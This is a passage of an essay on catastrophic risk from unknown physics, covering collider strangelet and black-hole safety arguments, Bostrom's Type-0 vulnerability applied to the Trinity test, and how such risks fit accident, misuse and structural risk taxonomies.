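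Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop neutral black holes. They sorted the theories by the distance at which gravity changes from its strong form to the familiar one. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth could not grow significantly within the lifetime of the solar system. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at every distance. The calculations assumed that black holes grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars.

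This argument is stronger than the one about strangelets because it traces what would happen to the hypothetical object until it either proved harmless or had a visible effect. A black hole's growth depends mostly on gravity well outside it, which physicists understand, and hardly at all on what happens inside. But the conclusion does not automatically extend to larger machines, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, had to redo the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

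### Whether we would be here to notice

The premise that we would have noticed a disaster has the same weakness as the safety record of nuclear tests, because people can only examine the record of a planet that survived. Even the Moon's survival is doubtful evidence, since nobody on Earth would have lived to report its destruction. Converting the Moon to strange matter would release several MeV for every proton and neutron, and the small share of that energy reaching the Earth would be enough to boil the oceans more than 100,000 times over.

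In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to remove this bias. For strangelets and black holes, they drew evidence from objects whose destruction we could have survived. The other planets are still there, astronomers have seen planets crossing in front of distant stars, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old.

None of this helps assess the risk of vacuum decay, another scenario in the RHIC review. Empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent enough collision might start a collapse that spread at the speed of light. Nobody could see it coming, so anyone alive to look would see an intact universe, however common such collapses are.

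Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If destruction strikes at random, once every τ years on average, the chance that a region of space survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were short, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They used this date and estimates of when habitable planets form to calculate, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They relied on the RHIC review for the claim that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators. This gave an upper limit of one in 10^12 on the annual risk from accelerators.

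Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation contained a fundamental error. If planets face a constant danger once they exist, late ones are as likely as early ones to survive for a given time, so the danger cannot be estimated from the Earth's formation date. The date matters only if a catastrophe can prevent planets from forming. Kent is right about strangelets, black holes and asteroids, but vacuum decay would prevent planets from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

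His objection to the last step is harder to answer. He argued that, under the RHIC review's most cautious assumptions, nature's rate is only ten times that of accelerators, which would raise the annual limit to one in 10^10. He also denied that one in 10^12 is reassuringly small when the whole future is at stake. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit covers only disasters that could also occur naturally, and they explicitly exclude engineered microbes and nuclear war.

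### The evidence in 2026

Theorists still cannot determine whether strange matter is stable. The equations for the forces between quarks are well established, but the computation needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of quarks, and even calculating the mass of a single proton required a supercomputer. In 2026, the person who found the plotting mistake in LA-602 gave a personal estimate of a 5 per cent chance that strange matter is more stable than ordinary nuclei. The chance that it is also not positively charged is much smaller, since dangerous strangelets, if common, would have had visible effects on stars.

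No one has detected a strangelet at RHIC or the LHC. This is better evidence of safety than the Earth's survival, because positive strangelets should be far easier to make than negative ones, and experimenters would have survived finding a harmless one. Kent had suggested that even a positive strangelet might be dangerous if a spacecraft carried it into the Sun, where he thought pressure would overcome the repulsion between it and nuclei. The calculations from 2026 indicate that the repulsion would be strong enough there too.

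### Inquiry or reassurance

LA-602 used the size of the nuclei to set an upper limit on the nitrogen cross section, so it didn't need evidence from nature. Physicists don't know whether strangelets exist or whether their charge would be positive or negative, and in the worst case they exist and grow. Physicists can therefore only argue that a collider is unlikely to make one, or look for places where nature would already have done so.

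In an essay of 19 June 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that LA-602 and the RHIC review differed in honesty as well as method. Readers later revisited the essay in *Seq Rerun LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*. In his view, curious men wrote LA-602 for other scientists and could admit that disaster remained possible. He considered the RHIC review public relations, because physicists who publicly admit any danger put their field's funding at risk. He concluded that an honest assessment now requires a secret project and a report that the public will not see for fifty years.

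Several readers disagreed. One argued that Teller and his colleagues could be frank because the military would pay for the bomb anyway, not because their report was secret. Another replied that a secret assessment cannot help a society decide which risks to accept, and that people who have spent years getting a machine built may be biased even in private.

The texts support Yudkowsky only in part. LA-602 also contains an overstatement, the word "impossible" in its abstract. The first version of the RHIC review does sound like public relations. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent quotes its claim that cosmic rays provide "ample reassurance". But he also records that the four physicists revised the review after criticism, and only then acknowledged that every limit from observation could fail and disclaimed any attempt to say how much risk was acceptable.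 Publication led to the candour that Yudkowsky found lacking, because outsiders could read the first version and object to it.

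## What a Type-0 vulnerability is, and whether Trinity was one

Bostrom nicknames Type-0 vulnerabilities, a class of technological disasters, "surprising strangelets." He introduces the class with Teller's question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but then turns to colliders because the bomb does not quite fit his definition.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either always or by default. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology. He thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than care.

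Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the present state of the world. Governments cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every determined individual, and no authority can reliably make governments cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false.

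The threshold for devastation, which is lower than extinction, is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. In 1945, 15 per cent would have been about 350 million people. That share is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

Three of his four types depend on what people want. In a Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes"), mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is almost certain to cause it, as would happen if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In Type-2a ("safe first strike"), a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to. In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up.

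### A danger that ordinary scrutiny misses

A Type-0 vulnerability exists, in Bostrom's words, if some technology "carries a hidden risk" and "the default outcome when it is discovered is inadvertent civilizational devastation". Here "it" refers to the technology, because people who discovered the risk first could stop.

He does not spell out how well hidden the risk must be, but a footnote describes normally responsible people who go ahead after giving a new technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny. This suggests that a risk counts as hidden if ordinary scrutiny misses it, even if somebody has thought of it. Otherwise strangelets could not be his example, since physicists had discussed them at length before RHIC ran. In that case, a flaw in the analysis would hide the size of the danger.

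An earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), kept these two kinds of surprise apart. Its list of ways in which humanity might end includes "Something unforeseen", a catch-all that excludes any hazard already foreseen. A separate entry, "Physics disasters", covers strangelets and begins with the Manhattan Project's worry about the atmosphere. The particular disasters in that entry seemed impossible on current theory. Bostrom was more concerned that physicists keep discovering strange new phenomena, so there might be other, more realistic dangers that nobody had imagined. Type-0 covers both entries, so for each example one has to ask whether people missed the danger or misjudged it.

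Devastation must also be the default outcome, which rules out most freak accidents. If a collider had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth and happened to do so, destruction would still not have been the default outcome of building it. Repeated use can make devastation the default even when the risk per use is small. At one in a thousand per use, 3,000 uses bring the chance of disaster to about 95 per cent. Devastation could also be the default if the chance was large but had been mistakenly estimated as small. For strangelets, Bostrom considers a hidden flaw in the analysis far more likely than a genuine accident at such long odds.

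He also describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1. The more damage a single use of a technology does, the fewer ill-intentioned people it takes to devastate civilization, and in Type-0 it takes none. His main remedies, intensive policing and strong global governance, would be less effective against Type-0 because the police and the governors would also believe that the technology was safe. Type-0 is the only one of his four types whose definition does not mention the semi-anarchic default condition. He writes that more caution could help if the first people to reach the technology were careful and a crowd of careless ones did not follow them.

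### "Castle Bravissimo"

Bostrom combines Trinity with Castle Bravo to show how a Type-0 disaster might happen. Bravo's designers overlooked the energy that lithium-7 would add. Bostrom supposes that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and that this was as easy to miss as the contribution of lithium-7. The Trinity test would then have ended all life on Earth. He calls this scenario "Castle Bravissimo", and suggests we were lucky that the physicists got the Bravo calculation wrong and not the ignition calculation. This somewhat overstates the role of luck, because the ignition calculation was deliberately pessimistic and the prediction for Bravo was not.

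He then explains why the example is imperfect. Suppose that careful calculation had put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent, and that it would have taken ten more years of study to find out whether the true chance was zero or one. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might have decided to test theirs first. If the air had caught fire, nobody would have intended it, but rivalry would have pushed them into a gamble they understood. That is a Type-2a vulnerability, in which the harm that powerful actors have an incentive to cause is a risk imposed on everyone. (Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligent AI as a possible real case.)

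The assumption about Hitler is open to doubt. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, suggesting that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler and that this may have dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb.

Because of such cases, Bostrom uses "inadvertent" to mean more than unwanted. The disaster has to come from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate. In a true Type-0 case, the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate adequately, because they wrongly believed that doing so would do more good than harm.

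The 1 per cent figure changes the original story, though. In "Castle Bravissimo" the physicists overlook the danger, so they would have reported no risk, and a treaty with Germany would not have corrected their mistake. A deeper problem with the example is that the bomb was a weapon. The American government built it for fear that Germany would get one first, and later used it against Japan. Governments able to settle their disputes would have had little reason to build or test one in 1945. Most of a weapon's benefit comes from rivalry, so a bomb project without rivalry would hardly be the same project. A weapon is therefore a poor example of a Type-0 vulnerability even if nobody suspects the danger.

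A physics experiment is a better example. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a collider starts turning ordinary matter into strange matter after analysis has found the chance negligible. Some twenty European states built the LHC together, so cooperation evidently doesn't stop people from building colliders. But Bostrom concedes in another footnote that coordination problems may affect even this case. The people who allocate research money may care more about satisfying curiosity, and less about safety and practical benefits, than the public that pays. Nations also compete for prestige. For both reasons, colliders may get more money than a well-coordinated society would give them. Probably no real technology is a pure Type-0 case, so it is more useful to ask how much the danger would have fallen with better coordination.

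### Trinity against the definition

The people who tested the bomb knew about the danger of atmospheric ignition. Teller had raised it three years earlier, and theorists had investigated it. They correctly concluded that the air would not burn, so they did not misjudge the danger in the way the strangelet scenario requires.

Devastation was also not the default outcome, because the danger did not exist, and this is the clearest reason Trinity was not a Type-0 vulnerability. Whether a technology would devastate civilization depends on the technology and the world, not on what people fear.

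In 2002, however, Bostrom called the Trinity explosion "the first manmade existential risk", meaning a threat of extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. He knew that ignition was physically impossible, but he argued that a risk exists whenever people have grounds, given what they know, to assign some probability to disaster, even if the disaster later proves to have been impossible, because they have nothing else on which to base their decisions. The two judgements are compatible, because Trinity could have carried an existential risk given what people knew at the time, even though the physical facts meant that the world was not vulnerable to ignition.

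This sense of "risk" has odd consequences. The risk was greatest in the summer of 1942, when nobody could have built a bomb. By the time the bomb was ready, calculation had removed most of the risk, and what remained was mainly the chance that the calculation was wrong. Even dropping a pencil is an existential risk if any subjective probability, however small, is enough.

The strict sense of "inadvertent" is harder to apply to a disaster that did not happen. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so the motive in Bostrom's 1 per cent story no longer applied. But the war with Japan continued, and so did the project. If the atmosphere had ignited, the causes would have included both the physicists' miscalculation and the governments' failure to keep the peace. Trinity is therefore at best an ambiguous case on this condition.

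Trinity was not a near miss either, at least physically, because no small change to the bomb or the weather would have ignited the atmosphere.

The safety of the decision is less certain, because Ord raises doubts about the wartime calculation. If air had been flammable for some reason the physicists' theory missed, they would probably have gone ahead with the same test. Trinity is therefore a counterfactual illustration of a Type-0 vulnerability. The actual episode was a false alarm, which the physicists investigated before they acted.

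If the physicists had worked out in 1943 that a bomb would ignite the air, the world would have faced one of Bostrom's other types of vulnerability rather than Type-0, because the risk would no longer have been hidden. Any government able to build a bomb could then have ended life on Earth, or threatened to. The report announcing the finding would itself have been very dangerous. Bostrom points out that risk assessment can increase risk by producing information that others can misuse.

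Readers have disagreed about whether Type-0 extends to dangers that people know about. In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom's proposals, one reader argued that we may be safe from some technologies only if nobody ever discovers or uses them, and thought the discussion of Type-0 was relevant. The author replied that Type-0 covers risks from unexpected phenomena, not technologies that are incompatible with civilization in every context. The author's reading is closer to the definition, which requires the risk to be hidden but doesn't limit the surprise to physics.

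### Looking into the urn

Trinity suggests that people can sometimes examine a ball before they draw it. The astronomer Ćirković makes this his main proposal in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He objects that the urn makes invention look random, and that luck is notoriously hard to prove. He would rather map the possible technologies and the links between them, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He argues that a good car mechanic does not need a precise description of every part, only a clear picture of what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail.

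A map based on present knowledge will not show dangers that we don't yet know about. Ćirković considers a similar objection, that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to what we know. He answers that experts have often declared things impossible that later became routine, such as finding out what distant stars are made of. His answer supports attempting the map but gives no reason to expect hidden risks to appear on it.

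We could still narrow the search for Type-0 vulnerabilities. Bostrom expects accidental devastation mainly from technologies that disturb nature in a new way or create conditions without precedent in history. Teller's question arose from such a condition, a temperature that nobody had ever produced on Earth. Ćirković also notes that people who settled space could test risky technologies far from civilization. That would protect people from a burning atmosphere, though not from vacuum decay.

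The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is less confident that people would know where to look. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy was not a fool, because without nuclear theory it is absurd to suppose that two inert lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together.

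Nielsen then imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coat of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, the magnesium would catch fire and burn hot enough to pull more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide. The fire could then spread across the deserts and burn everything in its path. The inhabitants would not have known enough chemistry to ask Teller's question, even though the answer on their planet would have been yes.

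Nielsen presents this mainly as a recipe that anyone who understood the chemistry could follow, which would make it Type-1. But the first fire might well start by accident in a laboratory, so the planet is a better illustration of Type-0 than Trinity is. He has made only basic checks of the chemistry. Such deserts also might not last, since lightning or a meteorite could set them alight long before intelligent life evolved.

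Like the cosmic-ray argument for colliders, that doubt rests on the reasoning that if a disaster were easy to start, it would already have happened naturally. Nielsen thinks this reasoning fails for anything that requires a rare arrangement of matter. People use it to argue that no form of ice could freeze the oceans on contact. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction have occurred by chance in billions of years, and someone who understands water could go straight to a dangerous one. He has in mind an adversary looking for a weapon, but the same applies to a researcher who wants something harmless and makes an arrangement that has never occurred naturally. The reasoning works better for burning air and for colliders, because those disasters would mainly require heat or energy, and both are abundant in nature.

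A small surprise of this kind has already happened in biology. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people, but Bostrom reported in 2002 that scientists suspected a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. Unlike the Manhattan Project's physicists, these researchers found a real danger they had not been looking for.

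Such cases do not settle whether the world is vulnerable. Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible technologies, and their danger depends on what else exists. Fire, for instance, is a smaller threat to a city with a fire brigade. Even an invention that wiped us out would not show that such an outcome had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, and he treats the two as positions on a continuum. A specific suspicion is much easier to test. Physicists could find out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere without knowing how dangerous other possible technologies are.

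The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says he has yet to see data showing that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage, which challenges Type-1. His broader worry is that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a bad basis for policy, as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". For every such scenario that favours more governance, there may be another that favours less, and the two are hard to weigh against each other. This objection has little force against the physicists' ignition calculation, which a few theorists did with almost no resources, but it has much more force against stopping a whole line of research because of a danger that nobody can name.

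## Accident or separate class: where unknown-physics risk belongs

Bostrom defines a Type-0 vulnerability by its outcome, but people who manage risks usually sort them by cause, because the cause suggests who should act and how. The risk that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere was an unknown-physics risk, meaning one that depends on how nature behaves under conditions nobody has yet observed or understood. A disaster of this kind might be an ordinary accident on an enormous scale, or it might belong to a separate class that needs its own remedies.

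### Accidents, misuse and structure

Analysts of AI policy have long divided risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe accident risks as harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Their typical example is a self-driving car that crashes because it misinterprets its surroundings. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly by malicious people, such as someone who fakes a video to cause political disruption.

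Zwetsloot and Dafoe added the category of structural risk because a technology can do harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions, even if it doesn't malfunction or fall into the wrong hands. Before the First World War, European armies planned to mobilize by rail on interlocking timetables. The railways worked as intended, but these plans forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions. Some historians think this helped to start and widen the war, though others dispute it.

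The division matters because each class draws attention to a different way of preventing harm. For misuse, this is changing a malicious person's motives or access, and for accidents, it is making an engineer more patient, competent or careful. Structural risks would remain much the same if any one person behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare them to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

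Atmospheric ignition seems to belong with the accidents. The bomb was a weapon, but nobody at Los Alamos wanted to burn the air. It would have happened because the bomb's makers had misunderstood nature, and a more careful physicist might have prevented it. Bostrom himself describes Type-0 as "accidental" devastation. Similarly, two Comet airliners broke up in 1954 because their square windows concentrated stress and cracked the metal. Their designers had not expected this, but people still call the crashes accidents.

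Some people resist the word "accident" because it seems to excuse whoever was responsible. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the author to mean that a catastrophe caused by negligence is not an accident. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He is right about how people talk about products, so calling ignition an accident would not settle whether the physicists had been careful enough.

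### The case for a separate class

A reactor meltdown involves a failure, such as a stuck valve or an operator misreading a dial. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, the bomb itself would have worked as planned, and the catastrophe would have come from the reaction of nitrogen in the surrounding air. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat harm from a technology that behaves as intended as structural. But ignition would have required only hot enough air, not a change in people's incentives, so their three categories, read strictly, leave it out.

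Atmospheric ignition can still count as an accident if the surrounding air is treated as part of the system, which is reasonable for a bomb meant to explode in air. If every disaster caused by a technology that worked as designed belonged in a separate class, that class would be very large, because successful products often have harmful side effects. Most of those harms do not threaten civilization. Thalidomide, for example, relieved morning sickness as its makers intended, but it also damaged unborn children in a way they had not looked for.

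Another argument is that the physicists of 1942 had no failure rate to learn from, so they faced what the economist Frank Knight had in 1921 called "uncertainty" rather than "risk". Knight used "risk" for chances that people can work out from symmetry, as with dice, or count from many similar cases, as with house fires, and "uncertainty" for situations so unlike any others that people have to rely on judgement. An insurer can make its fire losses predictable by covering thousands of houses, but nobody can pool planets in the same way.

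The lack of a failure record is a weak reason to treat ignition differently from other accidents. Anyone who builds the first machine of its kind also lacks one, and most such machines fail in ordinary ways. Some record does exist, since Ord and colleagues found rough error rates for scientific arguments, if not for bombs. A better reason is that a failure rate describes things that go wrong only sometimes, as when one valve sticks and another of the same design does not. Whether a given bomb ignites the air hardly depends on luck, so the physicists' probabilities described only their own ignorance.

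Airlines are safe partly because investigators study the wreckage of each crash, but igniting the atmosphere at Trinity would have left nobody to investigate. That difference comes from the size of the disaster, not its cause. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip gave American commanders false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. If they had believed the warnings and retaliated, an ordinary malfunction could have led to a war from which civilization never recovered. Conversely, surprises from unknown physics often do little harm.

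The most practical argument for a separate class is that the remedy differs. Better engineering would not have made the air any safer, and a more efficient bomb would have been hotter. The only protection was to find out beforehand whether nitrogen could burn. Engineers also investigate ordinary hazards beforehand, as when they test metal before building aircraft from it, but they can keep learning in use by starting with small batches, short flights or sealed rooms. This works when a small trial causes the same harm on a small scale. A trial of a reaction that spreads by itself may give little warning if it stays below the threshold, and it causes the disaster if it goes above. Such a danger therefore has to be investigated beforehand, which is possible only if somebody has thought of it.

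### Normal accidents and mistaken beliefs

Accident researchers have their own theories of disasters that careful people cannot prevent. The best known comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote about the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) retells his account. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled the cooling water. The backup valves were closed, but the operators could not see the warning light because a tag hanging from a switch covered it. Then a relief valve stuck, and its indicator made it appear to be working normally.

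Each of these faults was trivial, but a reactor has so many parts that billions of combinations of small faults are possible, and a billion-to-one coincidence is almost bound to happen eventually. Perrow called such an accident a "normal accident", meaning that it was inevitable, not that it was common. He thought these accidents were most likely in systems that are both complex, with parts that affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, with too little slack for anyone to intervene. The article *Normal Accidents* illustrates the difference with a dam, where one failure immediately causes others, and a university, which is complex but can easily find a substitute for an absent teacher.

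A burning atmosphere would be about as tightly coupled as anything could be, but it would not be complex in Perrow's sense, because a single reaction would do all the damage without a chain of small faults. It also fails Downer's other tests for a normal accident, which are that it is unlikely to recur and that it teaches engineers nothing new. The sequence at Three Mile Island might not recur if the plant ran for ten thousand years, and it did not change what engineers knew about valves. If a nuclear explosion could ignite the air, it would do so every time the same conditions were repeated, and the first fire would overturn what physicists believed about nitrogen.

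Downer proposes a different category, the "epistemic accident", which happens when an assumption behind a technology turns out to be false, although experts had good reasons to hold it. His main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the metal skin into 10-inch panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open one panel like a flap and release the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long.

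Boeing had also tested the skin by pressurizing half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, and found no major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, with properly glued metal sheets, and stood in a dry laboratory, while the aircraft over Hawaii was 19 years old and had flown in salty air with badly bonded sheets. Salt water had seeped between the sheets, and tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches. The test relied on the same mistaken assumptions as the aircraft's design, so it could not reveal that they were wrong.

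Ignition would have been an epistemic accident in nearly every respect. Downer expects such accidents mainly in highly innovative technologies, and he expects them to recur until somebody corrects the mistaken belief. Ignition's fit with this existing category is a serious objection to creating a separate class, because a mistaken belief would have caused it, just as one caused the fuselage failure.

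The comparison fails when it comes to learning from the event. Engineers learn an unusual amount from epistemic accidents, and Downer attributes much of the safety of modern airliners to decades of them. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), he considers cases where the first lesson might come too late. In one, a German company had altered a common soil bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. When researchers in Oregon added it to soil where wheat was growing, the plants died within two weeks. The American regulator's initial tests had used sterile soil, which lacked the other organisms through which the bacterium did its damage.

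The lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, later suggested that field trials could have let the bacterium spread and destroy crops around the world. The evidence for a danger on that scale is thin, and other scientists disputed her suggestion. Ingham withdrew her claim that the regulator had formally approved the trials, and acknowledged that her fears went beyond what she had observed. Downer defends her more strongly than the experiments justify. But the test in sterile soil is still a good example of a safety test that leaves out the most important factor.

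His definition also has an awkward consequence. Because it requires good reasons for the false belief, the same physical event could be an epistemic accident or mere negligence, depending on how hard people had looked. Downer faces this problem with the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011. The plant's flood defences reflected the best earthquake science available when engineers designed it, but perhaps not the best available when the tsunami came. Similarly, if Oppenheimer had ignored Teller's question and the air had burned, the disaster would not have counted as an epistemic accident, even though the physics would have been the same.

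### Unforeseen, bigger and worse

Knight's distinction is about whether people know the odds of a danger, and they may not know them even after discussing it for years. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord has a category for dangers that nobody has thought of, and he guesses that these "unforeseen" human-made risks have about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. To argue for taking them seriously, he imagines asking the leading scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the coming century. They would have missed most of those he discusses. Atmospheric ignition does not belong in this category, because scientists identified it in 1942 and disagreed about its probability.

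*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) comes closer. It sorts large-scale harms from AI into six types according to who was responsible, whether they acted together and whether they meant harm. Type 2, "bigger than expected", covers technologies whose developers did not properly understand how a large effect would come about. In one story, researchers generate artificial hate speech to train a filter, and the text leaks and spreads around the world. In another, a chatbot that advises people to get away from stress becomes so popular that whole groups of friends quit their jobs together. Type 3, "worse than expected", covers technologies that were meant to have a large benefit but had a bad effect, such as an email assistant that gradually teaches its users to distrust each other.

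Ignition would be Type 2, since the physicists expected a large explosion and would have got an unlimited one. But the remedies Critch and Russell suggest for this type, that AI systems predict their own impact and stay within limits, and act more cautiously as the number of copies grows, would not have helped much. A designer can guard against a leak or unexpected popularity without new science, because these are surprises about how people will behave. Nobody could have limited the bomb's effect on the air without first knowing whether the air would burn.

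They also offer a good standard for judging any such scheme, which is whether it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Sorting risks by whether the catastrophe happens on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but be useless. A separate class for unknown physics should have to meet the same standard.

### Ozone, Starfish Prime and a fertilizer silo

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced poisonous or flammable gases as refrigerants from around 1930. Chemists valued CFCs because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported far greater ozone loss over Antarctica than anyone had predicted. The models had left out reactions on the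 surfaces of icy clouds.

CFCs are the best real example of the kind of harm that the division into accidents, misuse and structure can miss. Companies made them deliberately for fifty years, and they did exactly what refrigerator makers wanted, so "accident" is an odd word for the ozone loss they caused. They also came closer to a Type-0 disaster than Trinity did. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone much more effectively than chlorine. He argued that if industry had built its refrigerants around bromine, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anybody knew enough to explain it.

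Before 1974, manufacturers didn't know that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Afterwards they knew but had commercial reasons to keep making them, and no country could protect the ozone layer alone. The problem had become structural, and governments dealt with it through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite this as proof that rival nations can cooperate against a technology's unintended effects. A risk can therefore begin in one class and move to another when somebody discovers it.

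On 9 July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton nuclear explosion, Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Scientists had some experience from smaller tests in 1958, and they expected the explosion to send out a radio pulse and trap electrons in the Earth's magnetic field. Two months before the test, President Kennedy had dismissed worries about the natural radiation belt with a joke, saying that James Van Allen, who had discovered it, expected no harm to it. The pulse was much stronger than scientists had predicted. It drove instruments off their scales and put out some 300 street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Some of the electrons stayed in orbit for years and damaged several satellites, including Britain's first.

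Here the physicists knew the effect but misjudged its size, as Bravo's designers misjudged their bomb's yield. The bomb worked, and they ran the test to learn what would happen. More calculation would not have taught them as much. This weakens the idea that inquiry can always come before the experiment. Sometimes the experiment is the only way to find out, and beforehand people can only judge whether they could survive its worst outcome.

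Many chemical explosions are easy cases, but some resemble Teller's question. In 1921 a German factory at Oppau stored about 4,500 tonnes of fertilizer, a mixture of ammonium nitrate and ammonium sulphate that set as hard as plaster. Workers broke it up with small charges of dynamite. Tests had indicated that the mixture would not explode, and the workers had fired perhaps 20,000 charges without trouble. But the factory had changed its drying process, which probably made some of the material easier to detonate. On 21 September a charge set off part of the heap, and the explosion killed more than 500 people.

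The dynamite had worked as intended. A small explosion had started a reaction in surrounding material that experts believed could not sustain one, which is what the physicists feared at Trinity. The long safety record was no protection because the material had changed. People call Oppau an industrial accident, and it is hard to say how a burning atmosphere would have been a different kind of event, except in size.

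| Case | Did the device work as designed? | Was there a record to learn from? | Could people correct the mistake afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oppau | Yes | Yes, but it misled them | Yes |
| CFCs | Yes | No | Yes, over decades |
| Starfish Prime | Yes | A few smaller tests | Yes |
| Burning atmosphere (hypothetical) | Yes | No | No |

The last column is the only one in which ignition differs from every real case. So if a separate class is worth having, it should consist of dangers that leave no second chance. These can come from unknown physics or from a faulty computer chip in a warning system.

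### Wartime pressure as the cause

One could instead blame the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this kind of explanation with a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were trying to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. The crash was an accident, and pressure from management and the market had made it more likely.

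The Manhattan Project worked in secret and under far greater pressure. A more cautious director than Oppenheimer would probably not have stopped the project, so the avalanche comparison fits in this respect. Bostrom's version of the story, in which the leaders knowingly accept a 1 per cent risk because they fear Hitler, also describes a structural risk.

But pressure cannot explain why the air would burn, or why good physicists would fail to predict it. One person could have changed the outcome there, because a better theorist might have found the missing reaction. Peace would not have removed the danger either. From the 1960s both superpowers used nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as digging craters. The devices came out of weapons programmes, but if the air had been flammable, a civil explosion could have ignited it too. Rivalry mainly determines how much time people have to find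 their mistakes and whether they stop when they find one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe present the structural view as a complement to the accident and misuse views, so an explanation can include both the war and the physics.

### Where current schemes would put it

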